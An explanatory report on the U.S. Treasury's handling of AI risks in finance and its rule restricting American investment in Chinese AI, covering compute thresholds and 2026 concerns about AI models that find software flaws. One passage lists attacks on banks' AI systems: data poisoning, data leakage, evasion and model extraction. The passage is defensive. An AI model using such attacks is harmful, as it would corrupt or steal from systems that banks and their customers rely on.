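# The U.S. Treasury Department on AI Risks in Finance and on Investment in Chinese AI

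## What Treasury does, and its first reports on AI in finance (2023 to 2024)

The U.S. Department of the Treasury runs the federal government's finances and plays a large part in protecting the country's financial system. It studies and tries to reduce the risks that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to banks, payments and markets. It also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies under a program that grew out of Executive Order 14105 of August 2023.

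Treasury's offices have very unequal powers. The department coordinates cybersecurity for the financial sector and runs economic sanctions. Its Secretary chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators that watches for threats to the whole financial system, and CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies. Treasury also contains the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

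Some of these bodies can give banks orders. The OCC writes rules for national banks, examines them and can penalize them. FinCEN sets rules on reporting suspicious transactions, and sanctions bind every American firm. FSOC can place a large nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but its role with banks and their regulators is mostly to make recommendations. Treasury's policy and cybersecurity offices, which can only advise, wrote the department's first reports on AI.

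### The March 2024 report on cybersecurity

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, gave Treasury 150 days to publish best practices for managing cybersecurity risks specific to AI. Treasury responded with *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024). For the report, Treasury staff held 42 interviews in late 2023 with the largest U.S. banks, a few small ones, trade associations, and technology vendors such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

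Impersonation was one of the banks' main worries. They recognize customers by voice, by face on a video call and by typing rhythm, and generative AI (models that produce new text, images or sound) can help a fraudster imitate all of these. In one early case, fraudsters reportedly used a synthetic copy of a chief executive's voice to take nearly $250,000 from a British subsidiary. In 2024 an employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million to fraudsters who posed as the company's chief financial officer.

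Attackers can also use AI to write convincing phishing messages, spread disinformation alongside an attack, and produce variants of known malware that evade detectors looking for a familiar signature. They can also use it to search a bank's systems for weaknesses, the worry behind Treasury's 2026 meeting with bank chiefs. Treasury argued in 2024 that if AI helps attackers find a flaw and write code to exploit it faster, they can get in before the bank has installed a fix. Most interviewees still saw this as a future risk. The successful attacks they knew of had mainly relied on tricking people and faking identities, and many thought banks could manage most AI-related risks much as they manage other IT risks, even if attackers had the advantage at first.

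A bank's own AI systems are targets too, and Treasury described four kinds of attack on them:

- Data poisoning: the attacker corrupts the training data, or the model's internal weights, so that the model learns the wrong thing.
- Data leakage: the attacker queries a finished model in ways that make it give up confidential data.
- Evasion: the attacker crafts an input that produces the output he wants, such as a fraudulent payment that a fraud detector will take for an ordinary one.
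- Model extraction: the attacker sends a model query after query and uses the replies to build a working copy of it.

AI systems are more exposed to such attacks than ordinary software because their behavior depends on the data that went into them. Treasury therefore advised banks to protect training and test data, which they may once have considered low-risk, as carefully as the data in their live systems.

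The interviews also showed a gap between large and small banks. One firm had about 400 employees working on AI for fraud prevention alone. Small institutions lacked the staff and equipment to build models, so they bought what they could from "core providers", the companies that supply the basic systems for deposits, loans and payments. Some had trouble getting their own data back from those providers.

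Money alone would not close this gap, because a fraud detector learns from past frauds and a small bank has seen few of them. One large firm, which Treasury did not name, estimated that models trained entirely on its own records had cut fraud by half, but Treasury did not describe the comparison behind that figure. Fraudsters turned away by such a firm would probably move on to weaker institutions. Banks could pool their fraud records, as they have pooled information about cyberattacks since 1999 through an industry body called FS-ISAC. No comparable clearinghouse for fraud existed, though the American Bankers Association was designing one. Several interviewees saw a risk that small banks would be absorbed by large ones if they did not get help.

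The report ended with ten next steps, most of them for Treasury and its partners. Treasury said it would work on a common vocabulary, since the interviewees could not agree on what "AI" meant, and look for ways to give small banks access to AI tools and the government's fraud records. It would help the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapt its voluntary guide to managing AI risk for the financial sector. It would also explore "nutrition labels" for AI products, which would show a bank what data a vendor used to train a model, where the data came from and what happens to any data the bank enters. The remaining steps covered regulatory coordination at home and abroad, research on explaining models' outputs, staff training and digital identity. The report imposed no requirements, and Treasury expressly declined to judge whether the law had gaps.

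Treasury cautioned that its 42 interviews recorded participants' perceptions and were not an authoritative assessment of how banks actually use AI. Interviews can show what practitioners worry about and where their projects get stuck, but they cannot measure how often attacks happen or show that a defense works. The choice of participants also matters, because the list includes no consumer advocacy group. All the participants told Treasury that existing regulation left room for prudent innovation, which is roughly what one would expect from regulated firms and their suppliers.

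### The public consultation and the December 2024 report

On 12 June 2024, Treasury broadened its inquiry by publishing the *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, with 19 questions and two months for responses. The questions covered how financial firms use AI, its benefits and harms, and what the government should do. Among other things, Treasury asked what keeps small institutions from using AI, how lenders check their models for discrimination, and how firms oversee models they buy.

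Treasury received 103 letters from financial firms, consumer advocacy groups, technology providers, financial technology companies, trade associations and consultants. Two Treasury policy advisers, Jensen and Laxton (2024), led the work of summarizing them in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. The summary attributes nearly every opinion to "some respondents" or "many respondents", so readers can see the disagreements but can seldom tell whether a bank or a consumer group took a given side. The exceptions include insurers, several of which argued that state regulation was enough and that federal rules on AI in insurance were unwarranted, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, which insisted that fair-lending law applies whatever technology a lender uses. Respondents also chose whether to write, so "many respondents" can't be read as a share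 of the industry.

The letters described older forms of machine learning used in almost every part of a financial firm, including credit decisions, trading, insurance claims and the detection of money laundering. Generative AI was newer and mostly limited to internal work, where employees used it to write code, search documents and draft reports. Some banks kept language models away from customers because a wrong answer could make the bank liable. Respondents cited a survey of 600 bank executives by IBM, which sells AI to banks. In that survey, 78 percent were implementing generative AI for at least one purpose, but only 8 percent were doing so systematically across the whole enterprise.

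#### Bias and unexplained decisions

Several respondents warned that a model trained on records from an era of redlining (the refusal to lend in minority neighborhoods) can reproduce that pattern. Others hoped that AI would help applicants with no credit history by considering their rent and utility payments. One respondent doubted that non-financial data would help, because it may not predict who repays. Testing for bias is difficult because not all lenders collect the demographic data it requires. Some respondents wanted lenders to search for "less discriminatory alternatives", meaning models that do the same job with smaller disparities, but they asked regulators to specify first which measure of disparity counts.

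The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons when they deny credit. The CFPB had already taken the position that lenders may not use a model too opaque for them to provide those reasons. Complying is difficult for banks that buy models, since the vendor may not let them examine how the models work. Some respondents wanted access to the models and to developers' unpublished impact assessments. Others objected that this much disclosure would expose trade secrets and personal data and help attackers.

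Credit law also does not cover every problem AI can cause for bank customers. One respondent complained that banks were wrongly closing more accounts because AI models for spotting suspicious activity were imprecise. The respondent said customers could not appeal and had no assurance of getting frozen money back promptly.

#### Privacy

The main federal law on financial privacy, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, generally lets a firm share a customer's nonpublic information with outsiders unless the customer opts out. Several respondents wanted firms to need the customer's permission first. Others thought the current protections were sufficient and feared that stricter ones would hinder model development, particularly if a firm had to remove someone's data from a model it had already trained. A third group thought consent was irrelevant when a customer has no comparable service to switch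 to, and preferred limits on how much data firms may collect.

Respondents also disagreed about disclosure. Some wanted firms to disclose what data they collect and how they use it, while others said this can tip off fraudsters.

#### Third-party concentration

Third-party concentration means that many financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers. Treasury wrote about this problem before it turned to AI, in its February 2023 report *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services*. Cloud services are computing power and software that a firm rents over the internet, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the American market. In March 2021, an update to Microsoft's log-in system caused a nearly global outage of its cloud services.

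Banks cannot easily keep a second cloud provider on standby. No institution told Treasury that it could run its core operations on several public clouds at once, and plans for leaving a provider typically spanned months or years. Even the largest institutions had difficulty negotiating with providers. One early adopter received a draft contract that would have let the provider end the service without notice, and had to negotiate for a notice period.

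Yet Treasury could not say how dangerous the concentration was. Regulators had no common definition of a critical cloud service and no agreed way to measure dependence, and each saw only the firms it supervised. Large providers also have advantages, such as fixing newly discovered flaws faster, so the number of suppliers alone is a poor measure of the danger.

In their 2024 letters, respondents raised the same concern about AI. Many applications may depend on a few foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), so trouble at one developer could spread through the financial system. Respondents also feared herding, in which firms with connected models or shared data all move the same way at once. Some proposed that regulators certify AI products so that buyers could recognize sound ones, but one respondent warned that a licensing requirement could make the concentration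 worse.

This reflects a gap in legal authority. The Bank Service Company Act lets the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. The credit union regulator had a similar temporary power, which it lost in 2001.

#### What Treasury recommended

Jensen and Laxton closed with five recommendations, mostly worded as calls to "continue", "coordinate" and "explore". Treasury asked regulators to clarify how firms should test models for discriminatory effects. It also asked them to look at whether existing consumer law lets people understand, control and correct the data that models use, but took no side between opt-in and opt-out. It suggested monitoring concentration among AI providers, and recommended that financial firms check each use of AI against existing law before deployment and periodically afterward.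 Its firmest request was to Congress, where it backed FSOC's call for a law giving the relevant agencies power to examine outside suppliers. The report came out in the last weeks of the Biden administration, so any follow-up fell to the next administration.

### Warnings from FSOC and FinCEN

FSOC first named the use of AI in finance as a vulnerability in its 2023 annual report, a designation that creates no duty for anyone. It recommended close monitoring then and again in 2024. On 13 November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert on deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video that imitate real people or invent new ones. The alert was more relevant to banks' daily work, because they must by law report suspicious activity and it listed warning signs to look for. These include an identity photo that matches an online gallery of AI-generated faces, a customer who uses a third-party webcam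 plug-in during a live video check, a device whose location does not fit the identity documents, and a new account that quickly sends large sums to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges. FinCEN asked banks to put a set phrase in their reports of such cases so that it could find them.

### Treasury as a user of AI

Treasury's payments arm, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, has used AI to catch fraud involving government checks. Treasury credited a detection process that uses AI with recovering over $375 million in fiscal year 2023. Jensen and Laxton put the recoveries from machine learning at $1 billion for fiscal 2024. The better-known figure of more than $4 billion for that year covers all of Treasury's improved fraud controls, including the check work. Neither report estimates how much the bureau would have recovered without the software or how many legitimate checks the software flagged,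 so the sums show that the tool was useful but not how much it added.

Researchers have examined the automated selection of tax audits much more closely. In 2023, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, including researchers from Stanford and Treasury's own tax analysis office, published *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They had access to about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. Because the IRS does not record a taxpayer's race, they estimated the probability that each person was Black from first name, surname and place of residence.

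Such guesses contain errors, and the errors may be related to who gets audited. The team therefore calculated the disparity in two ways. The true value should lie between the two results if certain conditions hold, which the team could partly check against voter records that state people's race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

The software was not programmed to consider race. Most of the disparity arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, and within that group the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others. To find out why, the researchers built alternative selection models that predicted different things. When a model ranked returns by the total amount of tax underreported, Black claimants did not face higher audit rates. When it ranked them by the chance of any error,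 or targeted only wrongly claimed credits, the rate for Black claimants rose. Both of those targets steer the IRS toward small mistakes on simple returns and away from larger sums on complicated ones, such as returns with business income, which cost more to audit. They can still seem sensible to an agency that wants few wasted audits.

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. That September, he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and certain other refundable credits.

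## How the outbound investment rule was built and how its AI tests work (August 2023 to January 2025)

Before 2025, an American fund could generally buy part of a private Chinese AI company, take a seat on its board and help it hire engineers without telling the U.S. government. Export controls, which the Commerce Department runs, restrict sales of advanced chips and other sensitive technology to China. CFIUS covers only foreign investment in the United States. Neither covered American investment in Chinese companies. President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023 to close that gap. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *US Government Proposes the Regulation of Sensitive Outbound Investments* (2023) that the order was presented as a complement to export controls and CFIUS.

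Chinese AI companies raise most of their capital at home, so American money was only part of Treasury's concern. Treasury argued that a well-known American investor also brings prestige, management advice, introductions to skilled people and other investors, and access to markets. The Chinese government could then direct the company's work toward military uses or force it to hand over its technology.

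### American money in Chinese AI

In early 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a count of American investments in Chinese AI companies. It found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals between 2015 and 2021, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms*. Those deals were 17 percent of all the investment deals in Chinese AI companies that CSET could find. They raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the money invested in Chinese AI companies in those years.

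The $40.2 billion is the combined size of all funding rounds that included at least one American investor. CSET could not tell how much of it came from Americans. If an American fund contributed $5 million to a $100 million round, the total includes the whole $100 million. CSET also relied on Crunchbase, a commercial database, so the total leaves out any deal not recorded there.

In *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 760 deals by 243 American investors from 2015 to 2023. Its dollar total was almost the same, at $40.29 billion, even though it covered two more years and nearly twice as many deals, so the two groups probably counted differently.

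Neither count measures the help that came with the money. About 91 percent of the American deals in CSET's data were venture capital investments, in which investors often coach young companies. But CSET acknowledged that financial data alone cannot show how common or valuable such coaching was, as Fox Business also reported in *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms*. So there is good evidence that Americans often took part, but very little about what difference they made. One critic told Treasury that its plan relied on assumptions about Chinese companies that the evidence did not support. Treasury responded mainly by citing the president's findings in the executive order.

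CSET also concluded that the government had no good way to monitor these investments. That is a strong argument for making investors report their deals, but a weaker one for banning the deals.

### From the executive order to the final rule

The order declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. It named China, with Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern and identified three technologies: semiconductors, quantum information and AI. Treasury published an advance notice the same day asking for comments on its ideas, and received 60 letters. A full proposal followed on 21 June 2024 and drew more than 40. Treasury issued the final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), on 28 October 2024, and it took effect on 2 January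 2025.

One commenter argued that IEEPA could not support such a rule because the statute protects the exchange of information, and an investor's expertise is information. Treasury replied that it was regulating only transactions. The rule therefore does not cover an American who advises a Chinese AI company without taking a stake, unless the arrangement is a way of evading the rule. Such advice was a large part of what worried Treasury, so the rule works only to the extent that expertise comes with ownership. Congress has since given the program its own statute, the COINS Act of December 2025.

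The AI provisions changed considerably as the rule developed. The 2023 notice's definition of AI, which CSET discussed in *Scoping AI for National Security*, covered any machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. That includes much ordinary software, so the restrictions depended mainly on what a system was used for. Treasury considered banning investment in companies whose AI was "exclusively" or "primarily" for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use. It would have required notification for other uses, including cybersecurity, robot control, facial recognition and tracking people's location without their cooperation, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Proposes New Regulatory Regime for Certain Outbound Investments*.

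In 2024 Treasury adopted a new, equally broad definition of AI from Executive Order 14110, the Biden order on AI that had also prompted Treasury's cybersecurity report. The larger change was a second kind of test, based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Treasury also dropped the word "primarily" and listed image recognition and location tracking as examples of features that can serve mass surveillance. After companies objected that such features are common in commercial products, the final rule clarified that having one does not automatically make a product a surveillance system.

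### Which deals the rule covers

An investor has to work out whether a U.S. person is involved, whether the deal is a covered transaction, whether the company is a covered foreign person, and what the investor knows or ought to know.

A U.S. person is any American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, any company organized under American law, including its foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. Foreign subsidiaries are not U.S. persons, but an American parent must take all reasonable steps to keep them out of prohibited deals and must report their notifiable ones. An American executive at a foreign fund may not direct a deal that would be prohibited for a U.S. person, but can step aside and let colleagues decide.

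Covered transactions include buying shares, making a loan that carries ownership-like rights such as a board seat, and converting debt into shares. They also include joint ventures and building or buying facilities in China to start a covered line of work. A passive stake in a foreign fund counts if the investor knows the fund is likely to invest in the three Chinese sectors and the fund then makes a covered transaction. Ordinary loans, licensing agreements and consulting contracts do not count.

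A covered foreign person is usually a Chinese company, or one at least half owned by Chinese persons, that does the kinds of technology work listed in the rule. The company can be outside China, so a startup in California can qualify if its majority owner is a Chinese citizen without permanent residence in the United States. The definition also covers holding companies anywhere that have a stake in such a business, if that business accounts for more than half of their revenue, net income, capital spending or operating costs. Investors test each measure separately, so a holding company is not covered on that basis if the business accounts for 20 percent of its revenue and 31 percent of its capital spending.

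Treasury refused to publish a list of covered companies because it would soon go out of date, miss young startups and encourage companies to restructure to get off it. Investors therefore have to find out for themselves whether a company is covered, and they are responsible for anything that a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned up. Lawyers asked for a safe harbor, a set of steps that would guarantee protection from penalties, because Chinese companies may be unwilling or legally unable to answer questions. Treasury declined, but promised to consider all the circumstances. For example, a startup's refusal to say how it trained its model may be a warning sign but is not conclusive.

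Several kinds of deal are exempt:

- Publicly traded securities, and shares in registered funds such as mutual funds and index funds.
- A passive stake in a private fund, if the investor commits no more than $2 million or has a binding promise that the fund will not use the money for a covered deal.
- Shares or options that an employee receives as pay.
- Payments on binding commitments made before 2 January 2025.

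The exemptions for securities and funds don't apply if the investor gets rights beyond the usual protections of a minority shareholder. For example, a purchase of listed shares that comes with a board seat is not exempt. The Treasury Secretary can also exempt a deal in the national interest, but Treasury expected to do this only in exceptional cases.

### The AI tiers

If a deal meets all these tests, its treatment depends on what AI systems the company develops. Any one of the conditions for a ban is enough to prohibit the deal.

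| The company develops an AI system that is... | The deal is... |
|---|---|
| designed exclusively for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by the company for such use | prohibited |
| trained with more than 10^25 operations | prohibited |
| trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | prohibited |
| designed for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, but not exclusively | notifiable |
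| intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) or controlling robots | notifiable |
| trained with more than 10^23 operations | notifiable |

The AI part of the rule does not cover a company whose AI meets none of these conditions, but the rule may still cover that company because of its work on chips or quantum technology.

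It is hard to tell from outside a company whether a system was "designed" or "exclusively designed" for a particular use. Treasury suggested looking at the company's funders, customers, training data and testing methods. Commenters asked Treasury to exempt medical robots and cars, but it refused because much of the technology for controlling robots has both civilian and military uses.

Companies also feared that the broad definition would cover anyone who built a product on someone else's model. Treasury addressed this by limiting what counts as "developing" a model. Using another company's model does not count, but substantially modifying it or removing its safeguards does. A company may also fine-tune a model (train it further on its own data) strictly for internal, noncommercial purposes without triggering the rule, unless those purposes are military, intelligence or surveillance work,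 forensics, penetration testing or robot control. These exceptions do not include cybersecurity, so a Chinese company can adapt a model to defend its own network.

### Blacklisted companies

A notifiable deal becomes prohibited if the company is on one of several government blacklists. These include the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and Treasury's list of Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies. Treasury reasoned that the government had already found these companies to be a threat, so even their less sensitive work should be off limits to American investors.

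Treasury put SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, on the military-industrial list in December 2021. That listing bars Americans from buying SenseTime's publicly traded securities but does not cover private stakes in its business. The outbound rule covers private deals, though it exempts most purchases of public securities. If SenseTime develops a model trained with more than 10^23 operations, the rule prohibits private investments that would require only a notice for a company not on the list.

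### Notices and penalties

An investor must report a notifiable deal within 30 days after completing it. The notice describes the parties, the price, the commercial reason for the deal, and the company's technology and known customers. The investor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. An investor who learns only afterwards that a deal was covered must report it within 30 days of finding out, even if the rule prohibits the deal.

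Treasury does not approve deals beforehand. In *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024), it explained that it would not review deals case by case and that investors must classify their own. After filing, an investor may get only an automatic receipt. CFIUS, by contrast, examines individual transactions.

When Treasury issued the rule, the maximum civil penalty was the greater of $368,136 or twice the value of the deal. Willful violators face criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited stake.

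Treasury expected few deals to be affected. The commercial database PitchBook showed 180 American investors making about 318 deals in China's chip, AI and quantum sectors over roughly three years, or 106 a year. Because the data were incomplete, Treasury tripled the annual figure for its cost estimate and put the yearly cost of notices and record-keeping at $3.5 million to $8.3 million. The estimate excludes profits investors might lose on abandoned deals, which Treasury considered too speculative to calculate.

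### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 about a week before the rule took effect. An American fund that wanted to buy a private stake in DeepSeek in January 2025 could have estimated V3's training compute with the standard formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the model.

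V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation is therefore:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 33 times the threshold for a notice and a third of the threshold for a ban. By compute alone, the fund could have made the investment but would have had to report it. The formula is rough, but its result would have to be too low by a factor of three for the ban to apply. An investor who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 and think the deal was illegal, but the inactive parameters add no computation.

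The fund would also have had to check whether DeepSeek intended any of its systems for military use, which would prohibit the deal regardless of compute, and whether V3 had learned from another model. When one model transfers its knowledge to another, Treasury counts the training compute of both, so a "teacher" trained with 7 × 10^24 operations would put V3 over the compute threshold. An outsider may be unable to find that number, particularly if a different company built the teacher.

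### Why Treasury used training compute

Training compute measures how much work went into a model, not what the model can do or who will use it. Treasury knew this but chose compute over other measures, partly for consistency with Executive Order 14110. Compute also saves investors some guesswork, since a model above a threshold is covered whatever its designers intended. One commenter agreed that compute, despite its limitations, was easier to administer than the alternatives.

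Treasury used its judgment to set the exact training-compute thresholds. For the general ban, it had proposed 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26. Several commenters wanted 10^26, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, and one pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already reached 10^25. Treasury chose 10^25 after checking how many known models each threshold would cover and which countries they came from. For the notification requirement, it chose 10^23, the lowest of its three options, to include the smaller of the large Chinese models. It set a stricter limit for biological models, although one commenter argued that the link between their training compute and biological risk was inconclusive.

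DeepSeek-V3 seems to strengthen the objection. In DeepSeek's own tests it came close to the leading American models of 2024, yet it used only a third of the compute that would have triggered a ban. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. As companies spend more on training, it covers more ordinary commercial models, and as training methods improve, more capable models can stay below it. Treasury expected to have to revise the thresholds, and the rule requires it to review them periodically but sets no schedule.

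## Frontier models and the banks: Treasury's response to AI cyber risk (2025 to 2026)

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which aims to keep the United States dominant in AI. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, presents AI mainly as a source of economic growth and says banks should adopt it safely. In 2026 Bessent also had to respond to AI models so good at finding software flaws that they alarmed the country's largest banks.

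### AI as a source of stability

Under the Biden administration, FSOC listed the use of AI in finance as a vulnerability. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), which the council approved that December with Bessent as chair, has a chapter on "harnessing" AI to promote financial stability. In a letter at the front, Bessent argued that stability depends on growth, because debts are easier to carry when incomes rise. He concluded that regulators should consider the economic costs of their rules as well as the dangers they prevent. In written testimony to the Senate in February 2026, Bessent (2026) said that earlier reports had described nearly every major market as a vulnerability, and that the council was now "tuning out the white noise".

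Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for FSOC, applied the same reasoning to AI in May 2026, after four roundtables with banks, technology firms and regulators. She argued in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* that rules from a different era can make banks reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance can itself threaten financial stability. Her argument is plausible for a bank that puts off buying a better fraud detector, but less convincing for AI adoption in general, which can also make banks more reliant on a few outside vendors.

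The council's evidence for the benefits is also weaker than it appears. It cited estimates that generative AI raises individual workers' productivity by 12 to 56 percent, but these do not show that banks become safer. It also credited AI with preventing or recovering over $4 billion in improper payments, though that appears to be the fiscal 2024 total for all of Treasury's fraud controls.

FSOC continued to look for risks and set up an AI working group to monitor them, although the group must also find uses for AI at the regulators and hear from firms about rules that get in the way. Staff are working separately on preparation for cyberattacks and failures at critical suppliers. The council also advised financial firms to watch their exposure to AI companies whose valuations depend on high future profits.

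### Voluntary tools for banks

In February 2026 Treasury announced that the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a partnership between financial regulators and the industry's security council, had finished its work. The group included senior bank executives such as PNC's chief executive, William Demchak. It prepared six resources, intended particularly for small and mid-sized institutions, according to Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*.

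Treasury released the first two on 19 February. One is a lexicon, a set of definitions that banks, their software vendors and their examiners can share. The other, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, turns NIST's general guide to AI risk into instructions for financial firms. A bank first completes a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. It then consults a table of 230 control objectives (results that its procedures should achieve), sorted by stage of adoption. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explained that a bank only starting with AI can therefore begin with fewer objectives.

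Both documents are voluntary, but in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen expected them to become a reference point in bank examinations, audits and contract negotiations. A small bank could use them to get answers from a vendor, but it might also have to explain to an examiner why it didn't follow them.

The two tools carry out two of the ten steps Treasury set itself in March 2024: agreeing on a vocabulary and adapting NIST's guide. Treasury planned four more resources, and the group also worked on data practices, transparency, fraud and digital identity, all of which Treasury had raised in 2024. However, small banks lack fraud records and specialist staff, which a checklist cannot supply, and only Congress can give regulators new powers to examine technology suppliers.

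### Treasury's break with Anthropic

Eight days after Treasury released the tools, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Agencies had six months to phase out existing uses, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that his department would label the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

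Bessent confirmed on 2 March that Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products. He gave the government's reason on social media: "no private company will ever dictate the terms of our national security", as quoted in AFP's *US Treasury says stopping use of Anthropic's tech* (2026). Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand for unconditional military use of its models. It wanted assurance that the military would not use them for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It also challenged the supply-chain label in court.

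The change seems to have disrupted Treasury very little. A spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 of the department's engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding and had moved to alternatives easily. But five weeks later, Treasury warned banks about a new Anthropic model. In a June letter about AI and banking, Senator Mark Warner asked Bessent, among other things, whether the department had access to such models for its own testing (Warner, 2026).

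### The meeting of 7 April

Anthropic had found in its own tests that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model found thousands of flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company decided against a public release and gave the model to a limited group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It called this program Project Glasswing.

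On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the program, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank chiefs at Treasury's headquarters. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, but JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not. Reporters learned of the meeting from anonymous sources. The first account, Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), gives few details of the conversation but reports that Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Some of the sources said Powell's presence showed that the concern was financial stability and had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

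Officials and outside observers have described the decision to withhold the model differently. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold it back "until our officials have figured everything out". Other accounts describe it as Anthropic's own response to its test results. The company had been talking to federal officials before the announcement, so both descriptions may be partly right.

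None of the flaws Anthropic described was specific to a financial institution. One, in a web browser, could have let a malicious website read data from another site that the victim had open, such as a bank's. A bank cannot fix a flaw like that, because the software belongs to someone else.

The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders the same week as the meeting, and the Bank of England planned a similar discussion. In May a Fox interviewer asked Bessent whether Americans should worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, and he answered "You should", according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*. Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks* reported that he called the latest model a "step change" and expected other companies to match it.

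### Why one flaw can threaten many banks

Banks that run the same operating system share its flaws. An attacker who discovers a flaw can try it on any of them that hasn't installed a fix. Third-party concentration, where many banks rely on the same supplier, creates a similar danger if that supplier is attacked.

Kotidis (2023) studied a cyberattack that lasted several days and hit a technology company that some American banks used for core services. The company took its own computers offline to limit the damage. Its customers then lost their usual connection to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for sending large payments, and had to switch to slower, more manual methods. Banks that did not use the company could still send payments normally, which shows that the attack, rather than general trouble in the banking system, caused the disruption.

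Fedwire itself kept working in that case, but its failure would be far more serious. Banks sent more than $283 trillion through it in the first quarter of 2026, in over 54 million transfers, and Treasury uses it too. The private alternatives cannot carry all of that traffic, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). Mueller's sources said that banks had warned Treasury that advanced models could leave the Fed's payment systems vulnerable, and that these warnings led Bessent to take a larger part in AI policy. Banks, Treasury and the Fed had already spent years working on other ways to move money during an outage. Mueller did not report any AI-assisted attack on Fedwire.

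Mueller reported that Bessent then steered the administration away from a hands-off approach to AI and helped shape an executive order on advanced models. Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that he was trying to balance innovation against safety while keeping America's lead over China.

### The June executive order

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House had abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft after inviting leading AI executives to the event. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives Treasury sole responsibility for one task and shared responsibility for two others. The other agencies involved include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity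 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Task | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | 30 days |
| Develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 60 days |
| Decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, consulting other officials | Within the same process |
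| Design a voluntary framework for early government access to those models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 60 days |
| Issue directives and guidance to help community banks, rural hospitals and others get cybersecurity tools | CISA | 30 days |

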